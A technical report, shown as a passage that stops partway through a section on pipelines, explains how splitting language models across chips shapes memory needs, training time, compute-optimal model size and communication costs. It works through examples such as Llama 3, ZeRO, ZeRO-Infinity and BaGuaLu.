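# How splitting models across chips affects feasible model size and forecasts of training compute

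## What is being forecast, and why large models are split across chips

Large language models are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text. Developers train and run the largest ones on many chips at once, because no single chip can hold such a model or train it in a reasonable time. In this approach, called parallelism, different chips handle different parts of the data, different parts of the model, or both. Forecasters of AI progress often extrapolate the size of models and the amount of computation used to train them, both of which depend on how well many chips can work together.

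### Vocabulary

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. At each training step, the model makes predictions on a batch of tokens, a second pass calculates how each parameter contributed to the errors, and an update rule called the optimiser slightly adjusts every parameter to lower the loss, the measure of error. The parameters are grouped into layers, which are blocks of arithmetic applied to each token in order. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives 126 layers for the largest model in the family, which has 405 billion parameters.

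An accelerator, or chip, is a processor built for AI arithmetic, such as a GPU or TPU, with its own fast memory. Manufacturers use very fast links to connect chips into small groups called scale-up domains. Meta trained Llama 3 on servers with eight GPUs each, while newer racks connect 72. Slower networks connect the domains to each other.

A dense model uses all its parameters to process each token. In a sparse model, which today nearly always means a "mixture of experts", most layers hold many alternative blocks (the experts), and a small router picks a few of them for each token. A sparse model therefore has two sizes, its total parameters (all those it stores) and its active parameters (those that process any one token). The model card of *Kimi K3*, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2026, lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, less than 4% of the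 total.

Many muddled forecasts confuse total parameters, active parameters and training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Total parameters determine how much memory a model needs, and active parameters determine how much arithmetic each token requires. Training compute depends on active parameters and the number of training tokens, not total parameters. So training "a trillion-parameter model" could take a very large amount of compute or a fairly modest amount.

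### Two identities

Two formulas do most of the work in what follows. The first runs from the model to its compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The factor of 6 goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). For each token, the forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations per parameter. The backward pass, which computes how each parameter affects the error, takes about twice as many operations, or 4 more. The same formula holds for sparse models if it counts only active parameters, as *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) confirms.

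The formula leaves out attention, the operation by which a token draws on the tokens before it, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. By Kaplan and colleagues' accounting, attention adds a fraction of the formula's total equal to the context length divided by 12 times the model's width. For the largest Llama 3 model, that is 4% at the 8,192-token contexts of its main training stage and two-thirds at 131,072 tokens (own calculation). The formula is therefore reliable for ordinary pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but much less reliable for training on very long contexts.

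| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute by the identity (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9e23 FLOP |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8e25 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7e24 FLOP |
| An imaginary dense model | 1.6 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 3.2e26 FLOP |

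The notation 3e26 means 3 followed by 26 zeros. The result for Llama 3 matches Meta's own figure. The last two rows matter most. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese lab DeepSeek's report on its sparse models, describes a model with four times as many total parameters as Llama 3 405B, trained with about a quarter of the compute. A dense model with the same total number of parameters, trained on the same data, would have needed 33 times as much compute as the sparse one.

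The second identity runs from the hardware to the compute:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations per second a chip could do if nothing slowed it down. Utilisation (engineers write MFU) is the share of that peak that goes into operations the model requires. Chips run faster on less precise numbers, so a forecaster has to quote peak speed and utilisation for the same number format. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) specifies that work a chip repeats to save memory does not count towards utilisation. The paper also multiplies by a "goodput" factor to account for hours lost to failures, saving copies of the model and waiting for data. In this report, "time" means only time spent training, so it already excludes those hours.

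Meta's run again serves as a check. 16,384 GPUs, each sustaining 400 trillion operations per second (41% of peak), would take 67 days to perform 3.8e25 FLOP (own calculation). Meta used *up to* that many GPUs, so the real run will have taken somewhat longer.

Now take a larger cluster: 100,000 chips with a peak of 1e15 FLOP per second (about what Meta's chips offer), 40% utilisation, and 90 days, which is 7.8 million seconds. The product is

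100,000 × 1e15 × 0.4 × 7.8e6 ≈ 3e26 FLOP (own calculation).

That is a large training run by 2025 standards. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 2.1e26 FLOP for training, xAI's Grok 3 used 3.5e26 and Grok 4 used 5e26. All three were released that year.

### From compute to model size

A developer can use 3e26 FLOP to train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many, so the first identity alone does not determine the model's size. We also need to know which split between model size and tokens gives the lowest loss. A model that follows this split is called compute-optimal.

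The standard estimate of how to split compute between parameters and training tokens in dense models comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). They trained more than 400 models of between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and estimated the best split in three ways. In all three estimates, parameters and tokens grow at roughly equal rates as compute grows. Two gave a little over 20 tokens per parameter, which is the source of the usual rule of thumb. The third favoured smaller models, with about 60 tokens per parameter at a budget of 5.76e23 FLOP (own calculation). To test whether a smaller model trained on more data would do better, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and about four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task they tried.

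With 20 tokens per parameter, the first identity becomes compute ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N², where N is the number of parameters. Dividing 3.1e26 FLOP by 120 and taking the square root gives about 1.6 trillion parameters, trained on 32 trillion tokens (own calculation). Hoffmann and colleagues project 1.27e26 FLOP for a model with 1 trillion parameters, close to the 1.2e26 FLOP this formula gives.

Under the 2022 rule from Hoffmann and colleagues, the best model size grows with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for a model only ten times larger. Forecasters in 2021 would have expected model size to grow faster, because Kaplan and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that a tenfold increase in compute should go mostly into size, with 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the data. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the 2020 rule implies models about 166 times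 larger and the 2022 rule about 32 times (own calculation). Many developers had followed the 2020 rule, and Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the large models of the time were far too big for their compute.

The equal growth of parameters and tokens has held up fairly well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that it follows if loss falls about as fast with added parameters as with added data, as the fits show. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less firm. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites work in which better data lowered the ratio, while Meta's fits gave a higher one. For 3.8e25 FLOP, they put the optimum at 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the example run supports 1.1 trillion parameters instead of 1.6 trillion (own calculation).

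Meta also found that the loss curve flattens around its minimum as compute grows, so a model somewhat off the optimal size performs almost as well. This gives developers more freedom in choosing a size and makes parameter counts harder to predict. Developers who expect heavy use often deliberately choose a model smaller than the optimum, because it is cheaper to run, and train it for far longer than the rule implies. Llama 3 8B was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

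Sparse models push the ratio up again. Abnar and colleagues held compute fixed and varied the share of inactive experts. As sparsity increased, the best design had more total parameters, fewer active parameters and more training tokens. At fixed compute, halving the active parameters doubles the tokens and so quadruples the tokens per active parameter. If one parameter in eight is active and the best ratio is 120 tokens per active parameter, the example run gives about 660 billion active parameters and 5.3 trillion in total (own calculation on assumed figures). This model has fewer active parameters than the dense model trained with the same 3e26 FLOP, but more than three times as many in total.

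Nothing in the compute budget stops the total from growing further. Sarkar and colleagues, at Amazon, found that predicted loss kept falling as models got sparser, right up to the edge of the range they had calibrated, with 98.5% of parameters inactive. A stopping point appeared only when they brought in the hardware. On four servers running for five days, designs with more than 96% of parameters inactive used the chips too inefficiently to deliver the compute they needed. Nesov, in *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, makes a similar point about running models: most of the cost comes from active parameters and from the stored record of the context, so developers have little reason to hold total parameters down until the hardware forces them to. (More total parameters are not a pure gain, though. Abnar and colleagues saw sparser models do worse on reading comprehension than denser ones with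 the same pre-training loss.)

All of these ratios come from small experiments. Meta's fits stopped at 1e22 FLOP, about 30,000 times less compute than the example run. Converting hardware to compute is mostly arithmetic, but estimating parameters from that compute requires extrapolation, so a forecast of model size should have wider error bars than the compute forecast it is based on.

### What splitting does

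Splitting lets a model fit, and it shortens training. These are separate services, and a run may need only one of them.

A model that does not fit in one chip's memory has to be split across several. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, and each of Meta's chips held 80 (own calculation). Allowing more time does not remove this limit, which applies to answering a single user's question as much as to training. Training time is another reason to use many chips. A model of one billion parameters fits easily on one chip, but training it there on 15 trillion tokens would take about seven years at the speed Meta's chips sustained. Llama 3 405B would take about 3,000 years, if it could fit on one chip (own calculations).

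Engineers have several ways to split, most of which OpenAI's *Techniques for training large neural networks* (2022) describes in plain terms:

- Data parallelism gives each chip, or each group of chips, a copy of the model and a different share of the batch. The copies average their proposed updates after each step, so they stay identical. Used alone, it shortens training but does nothing to help the model fit.
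- Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer, so that several chips work on the same multiplication.
- Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different chips and passes data along them. Engineers cut the batch into small pieces that follow one another through, which keeps the later chips from standing idle while the earlier ones work.
- Expert parallelism places the experts of a sparse model on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold its experts.

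Tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism all divide the model itself, and together they go by the name of model parallelism. (For very long texts Meta also divided the text among chips, which it calls context parallelism.)

Sharded data parallelism (ZeRO and FSDP) is the borderline case. Each chip stores only part of the model and fetches the rest from the other chips when needed, but it still runs its own share of the batch through every layer, as in plain data parallelism. Sharding can therefore make a model fit in memory without dividing the computation within any layer.

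Large runs combine these methods. In the main stage of Llama 3's training, Meta split each layer's matrices across 8 chips and connected 16 such groups in a pipeline, so one copy of the model spanned 128 chips. It ran 128 copies in parallel, using all 16,384 chips. Every kind of splitting requires communication between chips, and the amount differs considerably from one kind to another.

Neither identity contains a term for parallelism, which acts through the other terms: how many chips can usefully join one run, what utilisation they reach, and how many parameters they can hold between them. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, and attributes most of that growth to higher spending and some to better hardware. Splitting has no separate share in that breakdown, although without it nobody could have spent the extra money on a single run. An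 earlier Epoch AI analysis, from 2024, found that growth among the largest models slowed around 2018. It suggested, as one plausible but uncertain explanation, that runs beyond about 1e22 FLOP had begun to need large dedicated clusters. A forecaster can treat parallelism either as a source of growth with its own rate in the extrapolation, or as a limit that engineers lift from time to time and that matters only when a planned run reaches it.

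## Working out how many chips a model needs to fit in memory

Storing a model usually takes 2 bytes per parameter, but training it takes about 16 bytes per parameter, plus working space. Dividing a cluster's total memory by 16 bytes therefore gives a quick upper limit on the number of parameters in a model it can train.

### Sixteen bytes per parameter

*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) breaks down the 16 bytes, assuming training uses mixed precision and Adam, one of the most popular optimisers. Mixed precision means doing the heavy arithmetic in 16-bit numbers while keeping the optimiser's records in 32-bit numbers. The backward pass computes a gradient for each parameter, and Adam keeps two running averages of it.

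| What the chips store for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The parameter itself, in 16 bits | 2 |
| Its gradient, in 16 bits | 2 |
| A more precise copy of the parameter, in 32 bits | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient, in 32 bits | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient, in 32 bits | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, takes 3 GB to store, or 2 bytes per parameter, and at least 24 GB to train, or 16 bytes per parameter. Training requires an additional, more precise copy of the parameters because many single updates are too small to register in a 16-bit number. Some recipes also keep a 32-bit gradient, which raises the total to 20 bytes per parameter.

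At 16 bytes per parameter, a chip with 32 GB of memory holds 2 billion parameters. A server of eight 40 GB chips holds 20 billion, and a 72-chip rack with 14 TB holds 875 billion (own calculations). The memory a sparse model needs depends on its total parameters, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, would need 26 TB at the same 16 bytes per parameter.

In practice, memory runs out at smaller model sizes. Rajbhandari and colleagues ran out above 1.4 billion parameters on a 32 GB chip. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit for a server of eight 80 GB chips at about 20 billion parameters, half of what the division gives. Intermediate results and temporary buffers take up some of the remaining memory, and some is left in gaps too scattered to use. In extreme cases, Rajbhandari and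 colleagues saw runs fail for lack of memory with over 30% of it still free.

Storing numbers at lower precision raises the ceilings, but the gain depends heavily on which numbers are stored that way. The optimiser uses three-quarters of the 16 bytes per parameter, so cutting the weights (the working copy of the parameters) from 16 bits to 8 saves only 1 byte, while cutting Adam's two averages from 32 bits to 16 saves 4.

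| Recipe (own calculations) | Bytes per parameter | One 32 GB chip | Eight 40 GB chips | 72-chip rack, 14 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mixed precision | 16 | 2.0 billion | 20 billion | 875 billion |
| 8-bit weights | 15 | 2.1 billion | 21 billion | 930 billion |
| 16-bit averages | 12 | 2.7 billion | 27 billion | 1.2 trillion |
| 8-bit weights and 8-bit averages | 9 | 3.6 billion | 36 billion | 1.6 trillion |

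The table counts only memory, and storing records at lower precision may make training less stable. Even with the recipe that needs the least memory, a given set of chips can hold a model not quite twice as large. Developers can make this gain only once, so it has little effect on a long-run forecast.

### Activations, and recomputing them

The forward pass produces the intermediate results, called activations, in every layer, and the backward pass uses them to calculate the gradients. Unlike the 16 bytes, the memory they take up grows with the amount of text the chips process at once.

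Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, derive a formula for the activations of one layer:

bytes per layer = s × b × h × (34 + 5 × a × s / h)

Here s is the number of tokens in a sequence, b is the number of sequences processed together, h is the width of the model, and a is the number of attention heads (separate attention operations that run side by side in a layer). The second term in the brackets comes from attention and makes memory grow with the square of the sequence length.

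For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, the attention term is 80 and the bracketed sum is 114. The activations for one sequence of 2,048 tokens therefore take 2.9 GB per layer, or 275 GB over all 96 layers (own calculation). The model's parameters, gradients and optimiser records take 2,800 GB.

Engineers can trade this memory for time. With full recomputation, the chips keep only the input to each layer and repeat that layer's forward pass when the backward pass reaches it. This shrinks GPT-3's 275 GB to about 5 GB (own calculation), but Korthikanti and colleagues found that it makes training take 30–40% longer. Their selective version discards only the attention part, which takes up a lot of memory but needs little arithmetic to recompute. For GPT-3, this frees 70% of the activation memory and adds 2.7% more arithmetic. They also divided the remaining activations evenly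 among the chips that share a layer. In tests on models with 530 billion and 1 trillion parameters, the two techniques together added 2% to the time per layer, compared with 36% for full recomputation.

Suppose engineers spread GPT-3 over 64 chips of 80 GB each, with 8 chips sharing each layer and 8 groups in a pipeline. Each chip holds 44 GB of parameters, gradients and optimiser records. With ordinary tensor parallelism, each chip in the first group also holds 56 GB of activations. The total, 99 GB after rounding, does not fit. With both techniques, the activations fall to about 10 GB and the total of 54 GB fits (own calculations, for the simplest pipeline schedule). A longer pipeline would not have cut the first group's activations, because the group would hold fewer layers but keep activations for proportionally more pieces of the batch at once.

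### What the three stages of ZeRO divide

Plain data parallelism wastes memory because every chip stores all 16 bytes for every parameter. ZeRO, the original form of sharded data parallelism, removes the duplicates in three stages.

| | What the chips divide among themselves | Bytes per parameter on each of N chips | Each chip's load: 7.5 billion parameters, 64 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | Nothing | 16 | 120 GB |
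| Stage 1 | Optimiser records | 4 + 12/N | 31.4 GB |
| Stage 2 | Optimiser records and gradients | 2 + 14/N | 16.6 GB |
| Stage 3 | Optimiser records, gradients and parameters | 16/N | 1.9 GB |

In stage 1, each chip updates only its own slice of the parameters and then sends the result to the others, so it needs optimiser records only for that slice. In stage 2, each chip also keeps only the gradients for its slice, deleting the rest once the chips have averaged them. In stage 3, each chip stores only its slice of the parameters instead of the full set. It fetches the rest of each layer's parameters just before using them and deletes them afterwards. This raises communication by half, while stages 1 and 2 add none.

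Stage 2 still needs at least 2 bytes per parameter on every chip, so a model on 32 GB chips cannot exceed 16 billion parameters, however many chips there are (own calculation). Stage 3 has no such minimum, so the limit becomes the memory of the whole cluster instead of one chip. For example, a trillion parameters spread over 1,024 chips take up 15.6 GB on each.

In 2019, though, Rajbhandari and colleagues built only the first two stages, because training time was already a tighter limit than memory. They expected a trillion-parameter model to take more than a year to train on the roughly thousand-chip clusters of the day, so they aimed for about 100 billion parameters instead.

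### Offloading to ordinary memory and disk

A server also has flash disks and ordinary memory attached to its main processor. Storing data there until the chips need it is called offloading. Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues (2021), in *ZeRO-Infinity*, used servers each with 16 Nvidia V100 chips, 0.5 TB of chip memory, 1.5 TB of ordinary memory and 28 TB of flash disk. They could fit a trillion parameters on one server by using the disks.

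The difficulty is speed. A V100 reads its own memory at 600–900 GB per second. When all 16 chips read from ordinary memory at once, each gets about 3 GB per second, and from disk about 1.6. How much this hurts depends on how much arithmetic a chip does for each byte it fetches:

share of time spent computing = (operations per byte × bandwidth) / (operations per byte × bandwidth + chip speed)

For parameters and gradients, the operations per byte roughly equal the number of tokens that the chip processes in a step. A chip that can do 70 trillion operations per second, fed by a link of 12 GB per second, computes 15% of the time with 1,024 tokens per step and 74% of the time with 16,384 (own calculations), so larger batches reduce the share of time lost to slow memory. ZeRO-Infinity also has each chip fetch a different slice over its own link and pass it on through the faster links between chips.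 It fetches the next layers while the current one is still running.

On 512 chips, this system reached up to 49 trillion operations per second per chip. Speed fell to 43 trillion for a model with 10 trillion parameters and to 34 trillion, about 30% below the best, for a model with 20 trillion parameters. Rajbhandari and colleagues attribute the slowdown in the larger model to its small batches, which they used because there was too little ordinary memory for the activations of larger batches.

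Offloading has slowed training far more in other cases. In *M6-10T*, a paper from Alibaba, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained a 78-billion-parameter model on eight V100s. A step took 89 seconds with all the parameters offloaded and 45 seconds with half offloaded. So a forecaster can treat offloading as a way past a memory limit, with a slowdown that ranges from modest to severalfold. Developers who are short of time have good reason to buy more chips instead.

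### Why memory seldom sets the size of a cluster

A trillion parameters at 16 bytes each take up 16 TB of memory, which would fill 200 chips with 80 GB each. Allowing for activations and other overheads, the ZeRO-Infinity paper puts the minimum at 320 chips. Yet when Narayanan and colleagues at Nvidia tested a trillion-parameter model in 2021, they used 3,072 such chips, running six copies of the model in parallel on 512 chips each.

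The reason was training time, which they estimated at 84 days for 450 billion tokens on 3,072 chips. They based this estimate on timed training steps and did not carry out the full run. At the same speed per chip, 512 chips would need 1.4 years and 200 chips about 3.5 years (own calculations).

The 84-day example understates how many more chips are needed for training than for memory alone, because it uses only 450 billion tokens, less than half a token per parameter. At Hoffmann and colleagues' ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the model would need 20 trillion tokens. Finishing in 84 days would then take about 137,000 of the same chips, nearly 700 times as many as memory alone requires (own calculation).

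This gap widens as models grow. The chips needed for memory rise in proportion to the number of parameters, N. The chips needed to finish on time rise with N², because a compute-optimal run takes about 120N² operations. Take chips like Meta's, with 80 GB and a sustained speed of 400 trillion operations per second, and a run of 90 days. The two requirements are equal at about 5 billion parameters, where one chip is roughly enough for both (own calculation). Above that size, time demands more chips than memory does:

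| Model (own calculations, 90-day run) | Chips to hold it | Chips to finish on time |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 14 | 190 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 1.6 trillion total, 49 billion active, 33 trillion tokens | 320 | 3,100 |
| Dense, 1.6 trillion parameters, 32 trillion tokens | 320 | 99,000 |

Sparsity narrows the gap, since inactive experts take up memory without adding arithmetic, but DeepSeek's model still needs ten times as many chips to finish training on time as to fit in memory. Memory determines the number of chips when there is little training to do, mainly in fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that adapts a finished model. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimated that one 16-chip server had enough computing power to fine-tune GPT-3 in a reasonable time, but that fitting the model in memory without offloading took more than eight servers. Memory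 also affects how engineers split a model, because a copy too large for one scale-up domain has to communicate over slower links.

### Testing the ten-trillion prediction

In *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) predicted that training dense models beyond 10 trillion parameters would probably require memory outside the GPUs, bigger supercomputers, or communication between several supercomputers. They based this on Nvidia's demonstration that 3,072 GPUs could train a trillion-parameter model. Summit, then the world's fourth-ranked supercomputer, had 27,648 GPUs, nine times as many. They offered this as a case where hardware might limit the size of models rather than their compute.

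Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Summit Overview* (2021) lists 4,608 nodes in Summit, each with 96 GB of GPU memory and 512 GB of ordinary memory. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2018) gives a total of more than 10,000 TB, including flash storage.

| Memory needed for 10 trillion dense parameters (own calculations) | TB |
|---|---|
| At 16 bytes per parameter | 160 |
| At 20 bytes per parameter | 200 |
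| At Nvidia's allowance of 512 chips of 80 GB per trillion | 410 |

| Memory available | TB |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's 3,072 chips (own calculation) | 246 |
| Summit's GPUs (own calculation) | 442 |
| Summit's GPUs and ordinary memory | 2,800 |
| Summit with flash storage | over 10,000 |

If only parameters, gradients and optimiser records are counted, Nvidia's 3,072 chips could already have held a 10-trillion-parameter model, and Summit's GPUs could have held one with 28 trillion. The prediction assumed that one model needed all 3,072 chips, which in fact held six copies, so its limit was six times too strict. It also treated Summit's GPUs as equal to Nvidia's newer ones, although they had 16 GB each instead of 80, which made the limit five times too lenient. With the more generous memory per parameter that Nvidia used, Summit's GPUs could hold a model of 10.8 trillion parameters (own calculation).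 The figure of 10 trillion is therefore about right for Summit, largely by luck, because the two errors nearly cancel.

The number of chips needed to fit a model in memory is a poor guide to what limits model size in general. Meta's 16,384 chips of 80 GB could hold 32 trillion parameters at the same generous allowance of memory per parameter. But training a 10-trillion-parameter dense model on 20 tokens per parameter takes 1.2e28 FLOP, which would occupy nearly 4 million of Meta's chips for 90 days (own calculations). Villalobos and colleagues were right that such a model calls for a bigger supercomputer, but the extra chips would be needed for arithmetic, and the machine would have far more memory than the model needs.

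### Record sizes that nobody trained in full

A team needs to run only a few training steps to show that a model fits in memory. Training it properly takes far more steps. Microsoft trained Turing-NLG, which has only 17 billion parameters, for 300,000 steps. Several of the largest parameter counts on record come from tests of whether a model fits or from short training runs.

| System | Parameters | Hardware | What the team ran | Training tokens |
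|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeRO-Infinity (2021) | 32 trillion, dense | 512 V100 chips | Tests of size and speed | No full training run |
| M6-10T (2021) | 10 trillion, sparse | 256, then 512 V100 chips | 15,000 steps in about 10 days | No count given; perhaps 30 billion at most (own calculation) |
| BaGuaLu (2022) | 174 trillion, sparse | A Sunway supercomputer with about 96,000 nodes | Speed test at 14.5 trillion; "capability" for 174 trillion | No count given |

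ZeRO-Infinity used offloading to run a model that needs over 500 TB at 16 bytes per parameter on 512 chips with about 16 TB of memory in total. This is real evidence about memory but very weak evidence about what can be trained in practice. At the speed measured for a smaller, 20-trillion-parameter model, training on 20 tokens per parameter would take on the order of 100,000 years (own calculation).

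M6-10T went further, since Lin and colleagues did train it and saw its loss fall. To save time, they trained it in two stages. In the first, all 48 layers shared one set of parameters, which fitted on 256 chips without offloading, and a step took 14 seconds. They then gave each layer its own copy and let the copies diverge. This stage used offloading on 512 chips and took about 180 seconds per step. For 15,000 steps to fit into ten days, only about 4,000 of them can have trained the full 10 trillion parameters separately (own calculation). The estimate of 30 billion tokens assumes 8 samples per chip, as the paper states, and 512 tokens per sample, the length used in its smaller experiments. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about a thousand times as many tokens. Lin and colleagues left open whether the model's size would help on practical tasks.

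BaGuaLu is the hardest case because sources disagree on whether its 174-trillion-parameter model was trained. *BAGUALU* (Ma, He and Qiu, 2022) presents a system that trains models of 14.5 trillion parameters at over 1e18 operations per second and "has the capability to train" one of 174 trillion. The South China Morning Post reported that the team had trained the 174-trillion-parameter model. According to The Decoder, the researchers trained a model of 1.93 trillion parameters in an initial test and showed that the larger sizes were possible. Members of the team also wrote *Challenges and Measures for Efficient Training of Trillion-Parameter Pre-Trained Models* (Ma, Zhai and colleagues), but its Chinese abstract describes the 174-trillion-parameter model as trained, while its English abstract describes it as "proposed".

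Such a model could plausibly fit in the machine's memory. Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer* reports that the machine has 96,000 nodes, and *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021), which describes the same generation of Sunway computer, reports 96 GB of memory per node. That makes 9,200 TB in total, while 174 trillion parameters need 2,800 TB at 16 bytes each. But at 1e18 operations per second, 90 days on the whole machine would deliver only about 8e24 FLOP, a fifth of what Meta used to train Llama 3 405B (own calculations), a model with less than a four-hundredth of the parameters.

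## Choosing how to split a model, and what each way costs in communication

Even when a developer has enough chips to hold a model and train it on time, the chips must exchange results, and the amount depends on how engineers divide the work. Most of the arithmetic in training is multiplying batches of tokens by weight matrices. Data parallelism splits each multiplication by tokens, and tensor parallelism splits it by the rows or columns of the matrix. Pipeline and expert parallelism assign different multiplications to different chips. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) argues that these four methods are the only ways to divide the work.

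They also calculate the traffic each method causes per training step. The table gives the total number of words received by all chips, where a word is one number (2 bytes in 16-bit precision).

| Method | Words per training step, all chips together |
|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 2 × N × (D − 1) |
| Tensor parallelism, few chips | 4 × b × L × d × (T − 1) |
| Tensor parallelism, many chips | about 8 × b × L × √(f × d × T) |
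| Pipeline parallelism | 2 × b × d × (p × i − 1) |
| Expert parallelism | 2 × b × d × (L − 1) × (E − 1) / E |

The symbols stand for these quantities:

- N is the number of parameters, b the number of tokens in the batch, and L the number of layers.
- d is the model's width, meaning how many numbers represent a token between layers. f is the larger width inside a layer.
- D, T, p and E are the degrees of data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism, so p is the number of pipeline stages.
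- i is the interleaving factor, which is 1 in a simple pipeline.

These formulas leave out attention between tokens and assume that each token goes to one expert and that tokens are spread evenly across experts. Real runs usually send more data between chips than the formulas predict.

This section uses one example throughout, a dense trillion-parameter model trained on 4,096 chips with 4.2 million tokens per batch (2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens). The model has 128 layers, a width of 25,600 and an inner width of 102,400. Each chip has a peak speed of 1e15 FLOP per second, so the arithmetic for one step takes at least 6.1 seconds (own calculation). The chips sit in servers of eight. The link speeds, taken from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), are 160 GB per second between chips in a server and 50 GB per second between servers.

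### Data parallelism and the two-word rule

The copies of the model work independently until the end of a step, when they have to average their gradients. They do this with an all-reduce, which adds up a value across many chips and gives every chip the total.

An all-reduce costs each chip about two words per value, however many chips take part. Suppose n chips each hold one number and all of them need the sum. A running total has to collect a contribution from every chip, which takes n − 1 messages, before any chip can know the answer. The other n − 1 chips still lack it then, and each must receive at least one more message. That makes 2(n − 1) messages among n chips, or 2(n − 1)/n words each: 1.75 for 8 chips, 1.97 for 64, and never more than 2. Chips can reach this minimum by sharing the work. Each one totals a different slice of the gradients, and then they all exchange finished slices.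 (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that a network able to do the addition itself can roughly halve the traffic.)

So adding copies barely changes how much data each chip receives, but it gives each chip less arithmetic to do, because every copy gets a smaller share of the batch. A copy does 6 operations per parameter for each token and receives 2 words per parameter each step. An example chip can do 40,000 operations in the time one word takes to arrive at 50 GB per second. Each copy therefore needs about 13,000 tokens per step for the arithmetic to take as long as the exchange, so a batch of 4.2 million tokens can be split among about 315 copies before the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic (own calculations).

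Below that point, chips can hide much of the exchange by sending gradients for the later layers while they calculate those for the earlier ones. Above it, they have to wait at the end of every step for the exchange to finish. Developers can enlarge the batch to make room for more copies, but they get full value from the extra tokens only up to the critical batch size.

Full sharding (ZeRO stage 3) needs 50% more traffic, which raises the requirement to 20,000 tokens per copy. Sparsity raises it much further, because all the parameters need their gradients averaged but each token's computation uses only the active ones. With one parameter in sixteen active, a copy needs sixteen times as many tokens to keep its chips as busy as a dense model's (own calculations).

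### Why tensor parallelism stays on the fast links

In tensor parallelism, each chip multiplies the same tokens by its own slice of the weights. With a few chips, engineers split only the larger inner width. Each chip then has a partial value for every output of the layer, and an all-reduce adds these values together. One all-reduce in the forward pass and one in the backward pass, at two words each, give the 4 in the formula. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat attention and the rest of the layer as one block, but models that run the two one after the other need roughly twice the traffic.

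With more chips, it is better to cut the matrix in both directions, into a grid. If the inner width is four times the outer one, as in the example, both arrangements produce the same traffic at 8 chips, and the grid produces less beyond that (own calculation). The grid's traffic grows with the square root of the number of chips instead of in direct proportion.

The next multiplication cannot start until the all-reduce has finished. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* says this method communicates more often than any other, because it needs an all-reduce after every one or two matrix multiplications. If engineers split the example model into 8 slices and 16 pipeline stages, each chip takes part in about 1,000 all-reduces of this kind per step but averages its gradients only once (own calculation).

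With eight-way tensor parallelism, each chip receives 188 GB per step. The transfer takes 1.2 seconds inside a server and 3.8 seconds across the slower network, compared with 6.1 seconds of arithmetic (own calculations). Engineers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism inside a scale-up domain. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026), a report on a family of open-weight models, restricts it to the eight chips in a server because only the links between them can carry the traffic.

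A wider model helps here because doubling both widths quadruples the arithmetic but only doubles the traffic. Racks of 72 chips also help by letting more chips share a layer before any traffic has to leave the fast links. A larger batch doesn't help, since it increases arithmetic and traffic in the same proportion.

Too high a tensor degree causes thousands of short pauses throughout the step, whereas an overstretched data-parallel run has one long wait at the end. Thin slices also waste time inside the chip, because it must read a lot from its memory to do little arithmetic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that an Nvidia H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic reaches full use only with square matrices of about 900 numbers or more on a side.

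### Pipelines and their idle time

A pipeline needs far less communication. Each token's activations pass from one stage to the next in the forward pass, and their gradients pass back in the backward pass. With 16 stages, each chip in the example receives 1.6 GB per step (own calculation), which the slower network can easily carry.

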